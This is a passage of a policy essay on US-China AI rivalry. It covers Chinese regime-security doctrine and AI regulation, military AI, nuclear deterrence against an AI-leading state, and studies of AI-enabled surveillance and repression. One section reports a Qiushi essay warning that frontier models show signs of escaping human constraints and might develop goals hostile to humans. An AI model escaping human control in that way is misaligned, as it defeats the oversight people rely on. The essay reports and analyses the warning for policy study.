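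A defender of the military case can reply that people sometimes profit from saying things that are true. Aschenbrenner's argument does not require China to be racing already, since he expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI later. The Party could then build on the work of Chinese companies that are only months behind American ones. A wish to escape regulation also does not explain Amodei's position well, because he wants stricter rules and slower development, although Anthropic would gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. The critics have weakened the claim that China is already racing and that America therefore has no choice, but they have not shown that a decisive lead would be harmless.

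The fear of AI-enabled repression depends even less on a race to AGI. Chinese security agencies can use AI on citizens in Xinjiang whether or not anyone in Beijing is pursuing AGI. If a few companies can weaken American law by citing China, people who worry about concentrated power at home have another reason to worry.

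## How China's leaders and analysts rank regime security and military power

The Chinese government has published its security priorities. The Communist Party's hold on power comes first, and military strength is one of several things meant to support it. Beijing's goals for AI are less clear, and Americans who argue about a race with China usually have to guess at them.

### What "political security" means

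The Chinese government's May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, makes political security "the primary goal" and defines it as "the security of state power and political systems". For China, this means protecting the political regime by keeping the Party in government, barring other parties from governing, and preserving the socialist system.

The white paper describes the people's safety as the purpose of national security, political security as its foundation and economic security as its base. It lists military security among the safeguards, along with security in technology, culture and public order. State power comes first in the list of China's core interests, ahead of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the people's wellbeing. The government says it approaches security in every other domain with political stability in mind, and AI is one of the 20 domains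 it names.

Official doctrine treats the people's safety as the purpose of national security but puts the Party's power first. The official justification is that the Party, the people and the country are "an inseparable whole", and that without political security China would fall into "fragmentation and disarray". Chinese citizens cannot vote on this claim, and the constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power, as Bequelin (2026) points out in *Shooting the Suns*. But the fear of disorder has a historical basis, since Chinese leaders have long looked to science and technology to rescue the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

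*Why Is Political Security the Foundation of National Security?*, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily, opens with the protests that broke out in Tunisia in December 2010 and ties political security to the "life and death" of the Party and the country. Tunisia's president fled within weeks, without a foreign invasion. A government that studies this case will worry about its own citizens as well as American military power. In 2013 Xi Jinping gave both worries as reasons to create a national security commission, according to a collection of his remarks in Lanzhou University's *Study Reference* (2025). Xi said China had to defend its sovereignty abroad while maintaining political security and social stability at home.

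The white paper connects the two by accusing "anti-China forces in the West" of trying to "Westernize" and divide the country. It promises strict measures against "color revolutions", popular uprisings like those in Georgia and Ukraine, which Beijing blames on foreign governments.

White papers are public messages, so they are better evidence of what the Party wants people to hear than of what its leaders privately believe. Von Sydow (2025), in *Sources of instability*, found that the 2025 white paper was specific about foreign threats and vaguer about domestic ones, and that it showed an underlying worry about strains on internal stability. Government spending gives some support to the published ranking. In 2011 China budgeted about 624 billion yuan for public security and 601 billion for defence. The comparison is rough, because the first figure includes ordinary policing and courts, and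 foreign analysts think the second omits much military spending.

### Chatbots, factories and a coming law

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Developers can learn little from that phrase alone, since the official list of 12 values includes democracy and freedom, but the prohibitions that follow it are clearer. They first ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and only later list terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

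A 2024 technical standard sets a test for this. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, so to comply, a developer has to build a chatbot that discusses politics acceptably rather than one that refuses to discuss it.

The 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a factory or laboratory that uses generative AI internally is exempt. This fits a government that wants to control what AI tells citizens while spreading its use through the economy. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 covers industry, science, consumption, public services and government itself. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that practical use should drive innovation,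 according to Yicai's *Planning Agency: Improve the "AI+" Policy System* (2026). Wang gave priority to mining, work at heights and disaster relief, and promised more test centres in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care.

Economic growth, like censorship, can serve political security. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that the Party wants AI throughout the economy partly to sustain its political legitimacy. Concern for legitimacy may also explain some of the Party's caution about jobs. National Business Daily's *Planning Agency Discloses Five Approaches for the AI Industry* (2026) reports that Wang said in July that the government would watch AI's effect on employment and start with dangerous, dirty and exhausting work. Millions of newly unemployed workers would be an economic problem first, but the white paper tells officials to stop non-political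 risks from becoming political.

China still has no single national AI law. At the November press conference, Wang also promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI (Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026)). Safety standards and ethical rules would cover an AI system's whole life cycle. Wang's July list of dangers to prevent consisted of data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, all of which could appear in a European law. China differs from Europe in who enforces such rules. An AI law may protect Chinese citizens from companies that misuse personal data, but it would not protect them from the Party unless courts could enforce it against the Party.

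### The army's part

The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Party rather than the state. The government's 2019 defence white paper lists supporting the Party's leadership and the socialist system as the army's first mission, and defending sovereignty and territory as its second.

Chinese strategists expect the next kind of war to be "intelligentized", with AI built into sensors, command posts and weapons. They see it as the successor to "mechanized" war, fought with engines and armour, and "informatized" war, fought with computer networks. In 2020 the Party's leaders told the army to develop all three together and set a goal for 2027. Pentagon reports on the Chinese military describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which the army would use networks, large amounts of data and AI to find weak points in the system that holds an opponent's forces together, such as a communications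 link or a supply base. Land, sea, air, space and cyber units would then attack those points together.

China's army is spending money on AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies outside the traditional defence industry with no reported state ownership. The notices show what the army is trying to buy, but they are weak evidence of whether the products work or whether troops can use them. They also exclude secret purchases.

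The army may also want AI to make up for weak officers. Its own newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions in battle. Software that does some of this work could also give Beijing more direct control over its forces. But if the army relies on software because it distrusts its officers, it may have nobody able to notice when the software is wrong.

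This resembles the Pentagon's simpler argument for military AI, that better weapons are worth having, and it does not require AGI or a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese leaders can also put the regime first without neglecting the army. If they think that losing a war over Taiwan could bring down the Party, military power is one of the main ways to protect the regime.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

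CNAS considered four interpretations of what is happening in China and found some truth in each. It describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley and might never become one.

Other analysts commit to a single reading. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI. The policy journal *American Affairs* calls this perhaps the most influential Chinese view and compares it to the way people think about electricity.

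The same journal describes another group in China that does want AGI but doubts that larger language models will produce it. This group expects AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars. The approach is called embodied AI, and it appears in the current Five-Year Plan. If they are right, a Chinese AGI effort might look more like a robotics industry than an American-style data centre. Transformer's observation that Beijing has not concentrated its computing power in one project would then be weaker evidence that China isn't trying to build AGI.

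The Jamestown Foundation argues that local governments have included AGI in their plans since 2020, and that the AI+ plan tied AGI-related targets to national modernisation. It sees the search for breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy.

Part of this disagreement comes from translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI means "general artificial intelligence", and Chinese writers also use it for systems that already exist. Su and Jia (2025), in *Beyond the Trap of Nuclear Analogies*, use it for a class of technology that they say large language models represent. A local plan to promote "general artificial intelligence" may therefore only promote chatbots. The plans show that officials want advanced AI, but the term alone does not show that they want a machine that can do nearly everything people can.

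Chinese companies may be more ambitious than the state. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The Party could build on the companies' work, so officials' intentions in 2026 are a poor guide to what they might do later.

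### The Qiushi essay

In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were already preparing for this risk when American companies began to warn about it more loudly. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a government safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

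The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further on 16 November. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so Qing Yuan may not have meant self-improving AI. The journal's website repeated the warning 11 days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which suggests that the editors stood by it.

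The essay doesn't call for slower AI development. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a change in policy. Qing Yuan proposes better monitoring, firm safety limits and AI that always stays under human control. Countries would start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The Chinese army is buying AI-assisted command systems, and the essay warns that such systems shorten the time for decisions and that a mistaken algorithm could quickly escalate a conflict.

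Fear of losing control of AI fits easily with concern for political security, because an AI that nobody controls is also outside the Party's control. The essay therefore should not reassure people who fear repression. "Human control" could mean control by voters and courts or by a police ministry, so a system that reliably obeys the Party would satisfy Qing Yuan's demand.

### What Chinese analysts think America wants

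Chinese writers often describe American AI policy as an effort to keep the lead. A comparison of the two countries' approaches in China-US Focus describes successive American administrations as pursuing technological leadership. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, argues that Washington treats AI as a national security tool and is tightening state control over it. Zhou cites the Stargate data-centre project, the reported use of generative AI by American forces to select targets in Iran, and discussions of giving a government-designated body about 5 percent of leading AI companies. Zhou also notes that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and sees a deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI.

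Others object to the whole comparison with the Cold War. Su and Jia, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think treating AI like nuclear weapons hides differences between the technologies. They add that treating China and the United States like the two Cold War superpowers leaves everyone else out.

Qing Yuan comes closest to linking American AI power to the fear of regime change. The essay accuses "certain countries" of treating too much of AI as a security matter, turning the technology into a geopolitical tool, imposing export controls and forcing a single standard of values on others. It calls on governments to respect each country's right to choose how it governs AI. It also contrasts Western attention to individual rights with what it describes as developing countries' view that those rights should be balanced against the public interest. Read with the white paper's warnings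 about "Westernization", the essay suggests that Beijing's fear, in its own terms, is that a dominant United States could use AI to spread its political values, encourage opposition and divide China without a war. Neither text makes this whole argument or offers evidence that Washington has such a plan.

A Chinese official looking for hostile intentions could find them in proposals that American writers have published. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These proposals come from a company executive and a think tank, and are not government policy.

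This makes some American offers more useful to Beijing than others. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would address the Party's first priority, if Chinese leaders believed it. They would have little way to check that the promise was being kept, because they cannot count propaganda agents or hidden software the way inspectors count missiles. When Trump and Xi met in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. That could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it does not protect the Party from the kind of uprising it fears most.

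## Does a lead in AI become decisive military power?

Aschenbrenner's plan and Beijing's fears both assume that the country with the best AI could impose its will on the other. Its ability to do so would depend on how long its lead lasts, how much the lead improves its weapons, and whether the other country could still retaliate with nuclear missiles if attacked.

### How long the lead is

Since 2023 every frontier model has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark results into a single index of capability. Most estimates from 2026 make the two countries look closer, but they measure different things. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at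 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. But in late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

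Estimates of how many months a rival needs to catch up depend on the method, and a percentage on a test can't settle the question. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. A Mozilla report also gave four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But by Epoch AI's measure, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes nearly seven months. Progress may have sped up this year, or the difference may come from models arriving in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, describes this problem, in which measuring from the American model just above a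 Chinese one gives a different answer from measuring from the one just below it.

Most of these estimates of the lead fall between four and nine months. All of them compare models that companies have released, so they miss anything a laboratory or an army keeps private.

The gap in computing power is probably wider. By Segal's figures, the United States had about five times as much as China in May 2025. Chips limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast it can train the next one. If both countries had the same model, the one with five times the chips could run five times as many automated engineers.

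A spy can therefore close the gap in models much faster than the gap in chips. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliable defence against sophisticated state hackers. He also cites a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and a reported theft of trade secrets from Google. Distillation passes on only some of a model's abilities, but stolen weights would end the lead in models overnight. China would still have fewer chips to run them on.

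### What Ukraine and Iran show

The longest record of AI in combat comes from Ukraine. Most small drones there need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming cuts that link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar found that drones that can steer themselves hit their targets around 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that can't. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs almost seven ordinary drones for each hit, or about 1.3 self-steering ones.

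This enormous improvement in one weapon did not produce a breakthrough for either side in 2025. Both armies use drones, adapt to the other side's drones, and copy what works. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same Perry World House collection as Brundage, credits drones with helping Ukraine hold off Russian advances and with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, where the defenders had far less to counter them with. If both sides have advanced AI, he expects it to favour defence, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit.

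The 2026 war on Iran is better evidence about speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

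Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

Speed alone did not rule out careful checking. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 people. But an officer who carefully checks an old photograph may still approve a strike on a building that has since become a school. If an army selects targets ten times faster and its error rate stays the same, it makes ten times as many mistakes each day. Nobody has published the error rates that would show whether Maven is more or less accurate than the human analysts it assists.

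The target count is also a poor measure of victory, because destroying targets does not necessarily make an enemy give in, as the United States learned in Vietnam. The United States and Israel had much stronger air forces than Iran before they added AI, so the war cannot show how much AI contributed.

Any advantage an army demonstrates in battle also tends to spread. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, and that AI systems tested on the battlefield are already reaching other countries. When a country uses its best system against a weak enemy, stronger enemies get a chance to study that system.

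### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Neither Ukraine nor Iran has nuclear weapons, so neither war tests nuclear deterrence, the main limit on what a country leading in AI could do. A country has a "secure second strike" if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Fearon's chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, argues that AGI is unlikely to take away this ability to retaliate. North Korea's population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

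Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, mostly doubt that a lead in AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. They make their case in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) and in more detail in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons, stop the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot down whatever they launched. Pimpale disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), arguing that a disarming strike has been unaffordable rather than impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

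Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that search for surface wakes. Pimpale would add a dense network of radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite spotted it. Some lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Winter-Levy replies that covering the oceans would take a vast number of sensors and drones, some in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. The defender could also play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Fearon mentions the option of moving missile submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy hunters could not follow.

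The attacker would also have to find all the submarines at once. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99 percent each, it has almost a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

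Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. If AI narrowed the search area enough, an attacker could destroy launchers without knowing their exact positions. Defenders can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster. But Winter-Levy argues that a country could improve its analysis of existing data without building anything visible, such as new satellites, so its rival might not know that it needed to respond.

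Missile defence would have to track the surviving warheads as they travel at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys, and hit them within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

Pimpale's argument about cost matters most here, but his own numbers do not quite support it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending contest. He then imagines the interceptor at $100,000, which is a hundredfold drop, but he forecasts only a tenfold one. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than either. Even a tenfold drop is optimistic, because research and administration make up only roughly half to 70 percent of spending at the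 two space companies whose accounts he cites. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the cost of making and launching the product would also have to fall by around 70 to 80 percent.

Even if an interceptor cost as much as the missile it was meant to stop, the United States might still be able to defend itself against a much poorer opponent. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could afford many interceptors for each Russian missile. It could not outspend China by nearly as much unless AI had also made America far richer.

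Attacks on command systems are the most uncertain part of the debate, because both sides keep the relevant facts secret. AI has already made hackers more capable, and a cyberattack need only delay retaliation until other weapons arrive. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and the most important networks have backups that use different software and frequencies. Fearon recommends disconnecting critical systems from other networks and using printed code tables. Some countries have also prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch automatically if Soviet leaders were dead.

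Such precautions preserve deterrence but lead to more accidents. Rendall and colleagues think weaker nuclear states that are falling behind may be tempted to let AI decide when to launch. An American lead in AI could then make nuclear war more likely without helping the United States win one.

Fearon's best argument is that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and no simulation could show reliably that they would. An AI that told a president it had found every Chinese warhead would be asking for trust on a question where one mistake could cost several cities. (The United States did not use even its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.)

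His confidence that defenders will adapt is easier to doubt, since they might not have time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031. If AI compressed a decade of weapons research into a year or two, an attacker might find a weakness that the defender could not fix for years. Lalwani accepts that such a rapid takeoff could change the calculation. But nets and decoys are faster to build than submarines, and some countries prepare early. Russia has already developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can take roundabout routes past defences, even though experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, according to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026).

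The attacker may not need to stop every warhead, either. Suppose AI helped the United States destroy 90 percent of an arsenal of 300 warheads and intercept half of the rest, so that 15 got through. Most academic theorists of deterrence think no sane leader would accept that, but American planners have long thought that the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 matters, and that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that try to explain why nuclear states keep competing for advantages they don't need, according to the theory behind Fearon's argument.

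Nuclear weapons also protect only what a country would risk nuclear war to keep. Moscow had long warned that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine still smuggled drones into Russia and destroyed some of its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, as Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts. Fearon himself thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore decide who governs Taiwan even if it never threatened any nuclear submarines.

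### Whether use matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power through diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy or an army. The country that gains most is the one that gets them into use across many industries, which may not be the country that invented them. Ding therefore thinks the contest over who has the best AI model is the wrong one to watch.

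Ding contrasts this with the more common theory that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American manufacturing. Japan overtook American companies in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, because American businesses were better at putting computers to use. In both cases, Ding emphasises education that trained many ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant scientists. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, Georgetown's technology research centre, makes a similar point about war. Other armies had motor vehicles and radios between the world wars, but Germany found a new way to fight with them.

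If Ding is right, a six-month lead in models matters little in a contest that takes decades, and China's effort to put AI into factories and hospitals is a better guide to its future power than its benchmark scores. His theory is weaker when applied to AGI. The technologies he studied needed people to learn new skills, whereas AGI might do much of the work of installing itself. The theory also covers long-run economic power, so it doesn't rule out a sudden advantage in hacking.

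Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, offers a way to test whether diffusion would close a lead or be too slow to do so. His model follows the gaps between a leading and a trailing economy in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Leads fade as rivals copy and invest. They also feed each other, because better AI is easier to put to use, and use produces experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful, a simplified version looks like this:

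yearly change in quality lead = c × (lead in use) − a × (quality lead)

yearly change in lead in use = d × (quality lead) − b × (lead in use)

The parameters a and b measure how fast each lead fades, while c and d measure how strongly each lead adds to the other. The leads keep growing if c × d is larger than a × b. If both leads fade at 20 percent a year, for example, the leader's advantage shrinks by about 10 percent a year when c and d are both 0.1 and grows by about 10 percent a year when both are 0.3. An intelligence explosion changes the sign of a, so the quality lead grows on its own and the gap widens whatever the values of c and d. A leader can also pull away without an intelligence explosion by spending its extra income on more data centres.

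Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader's and follower's economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of them, whether the leader's head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mostly made the eventual gap larger. In about half of the runs, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those runs involved an intelligence explosion.

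Those shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60 percent of his runs contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. Comparing the runs with and without an explosion is more useful. A follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then imposed the strongest package of controls on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure, avoided the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of the cases with one.

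Even a 100-fold economic lead might not let a country dictate to others. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they can't make its government do much against its will. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military dominance. But a country with a 100-fold lead could certainly pay for Pimpale's satellites and interceptors, which American governments have never been able to afford on the scale he describes.

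### What would prove each side wrong

The claim that a lead in AI becomes decisive military power would look wrong if the United States kept its lead through several years of rapid AI self-improvement but still needed about as much time and money as it does now to field a new weapon. Pimpale's version of the claim is the easiest to check because space companies publish their accounts. If AI takes over most of their engineering and the price of a satellite falls by half instead of 90%, disarming strikes will probably remain unaffordable.

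Fearon would be wrong if a navy could follow all of a rival's missile submarines for months despite decoys, or if interceptors could stop a realistic attack for less than the attack cost. Governments would hide the first result and might exaggerate the second. A more public sign would be a nuclear power giving up something vital, such as territory or its form of government, because a country with better AI demanded it. If China built more missiles or put its forces on higher alert, that would show that it feared American AI, but the fear could be mistaken.

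A country would provide evidence against Ding's argument if it had the best AI models, used them in only a few laboratories and military units, and still pulled ahead of a rival that used slightly worse ones everywhere. For Sytsma's model, the figures to watch are how fast each country adopts AI, how much it spends on hardware, and how much its AI models improve as a result. If the follower keeps narrowing the gaps in adoption and hardware while the leader still has the best AI model, the lead is temporary.

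## Does AI make autocracies harder to overthrow?

Researchers can already study AI's effect on autocracies, because Chinese police have bought facial recognition for more than a decade. Economists and political scientists have measured what happened to protests and arrests after these purchases. They know much less about whether the technology keeps regimes in power, because few regimes fall in any one year and those that fall differ from the survivors in many ways.

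### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful test comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They searched about three million Chinese government contracts for police purchases of facial recognition and compared them with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest, along with more high-resolution cameras to supply the images.

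If police buy AI where there is unrest, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people turn out on a given day but isn't affected by police purchases. They identified the local weather that tended to accompany unrest when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether such weather led to fewer incidents where police already had more AI.

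An increase in police AI of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by about a quarter. Weather that would add 20 incidents in places with an average amount of police AI would add about 15 in places with one standard deviation more. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other agencies made no clear difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

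Although the weather was random, police did not buy AI at random, and those who buy more may do other things that discourage protest. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, the result was statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. If police with more AI were also better at keeping incidents out of the news, unrest would appear to fall when it had not. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of incident.

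Even at face value, a fall in local incidents does not show that a regime has become impossible to overthrow. The researchers say they are not claiming that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed by Cheung (2024), argues that China's control depends less on facial recognition than on the Party's large human surveillance organisation, which tries to stop opposition before it starts. The researchers and Pei could both be right, since facial recognition may help most where a large organisation already exists to act on what it finds.

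### Arresting a few instead of paying everyone

An autocrat who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy people has to keep almost everyone content, for example by spending on welfare. Better surveillance lets the police find and arrest the committed opponents, which may be cheaper.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, tested this idea on about 3,000 Chinese counties. The Chinese government introduced surveillance systems in different counties at different times, so Xu could compare how early and late counties changed. The first system, the Golden Shield, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels and railway stations, and included tools for monitoring the internet. Counties that got it early increased their security spending by about 4 to 12 percent more than the others, and their welfare spending grew less.

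The government later added networks of street cameras. Counties in the pilot programme then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13. This is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to about one extra prisoner a year for every ten counties. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only cases that outside monitors heard about.

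By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. The first would be a success for the regime and the second a failure, but the data can't distinguish between them. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then.

Xu did not measure whether surveillance made the regime more likely to survive. Much of the technology was also simpler than today's AI, since the Golden Shield's first phase was finished in 2005 and the last camera pilots in 2012. But the study is good evidence that a government with better information about individuals will arrest more of them, which is one part of the argument about repression.

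Digital surveillance may also damage a regime's support less than informers do. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, in which both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life. But digital surveillance, which doesn't give people reason to suspect their neighbours of informing, did less harm to their trust in each other and to their view of the regime as legitimate.

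### Do digital dictatorships last longer?

The typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 since then, according to figures in Democracy Digest. The figures come from *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay by Frantz, Wright and Andrea Kendall-Taylor. It concludes that autocracies that use digital tools have become "far more durable" than earlier ones and than less technologically capable ones today. Of 91 dictatorships tracked between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average.

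Dictatorships may also be lasting longer on average because fewer of them are military juntas, which tend to be unstable. Xu, citing earlier research by Frantz, Wright and a colleague, notes that juntas have become rare over the past 30 years. Suppose half of all dictatorships were once juntas that lasted five years and half were party-run regimes that lasted 25, for an average of 15. If the juntas disappeared, the average would rise to 25, even though no regime had become harder to overthrow.

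The comparison between surviving and collapsed regimes avoids some of this problem, but durability may lead to digital repression as well as the reverse, because a secure government has the time and money to build a censorship system. The measure of digital repression is also much broader than AI. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) includes internet filtering and automated social media accounts, and its data end before the current generation of AI models.

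Trade in surveillance technology provides a narrower test. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the exporter in 250 of these deals and the United States in 215. About half of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports went mainly to established democracies.

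Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation raised the chance of a Chinese deal that year by about seven to ten percentage points. Unrest did not have this effect in established democracies, nor did it lead autocracies to buy more American surveillance AI. This supports Anthropic's and Drexel's warnings that governments use Chinese technology for political control, although the deals also include systems for ordinary security.

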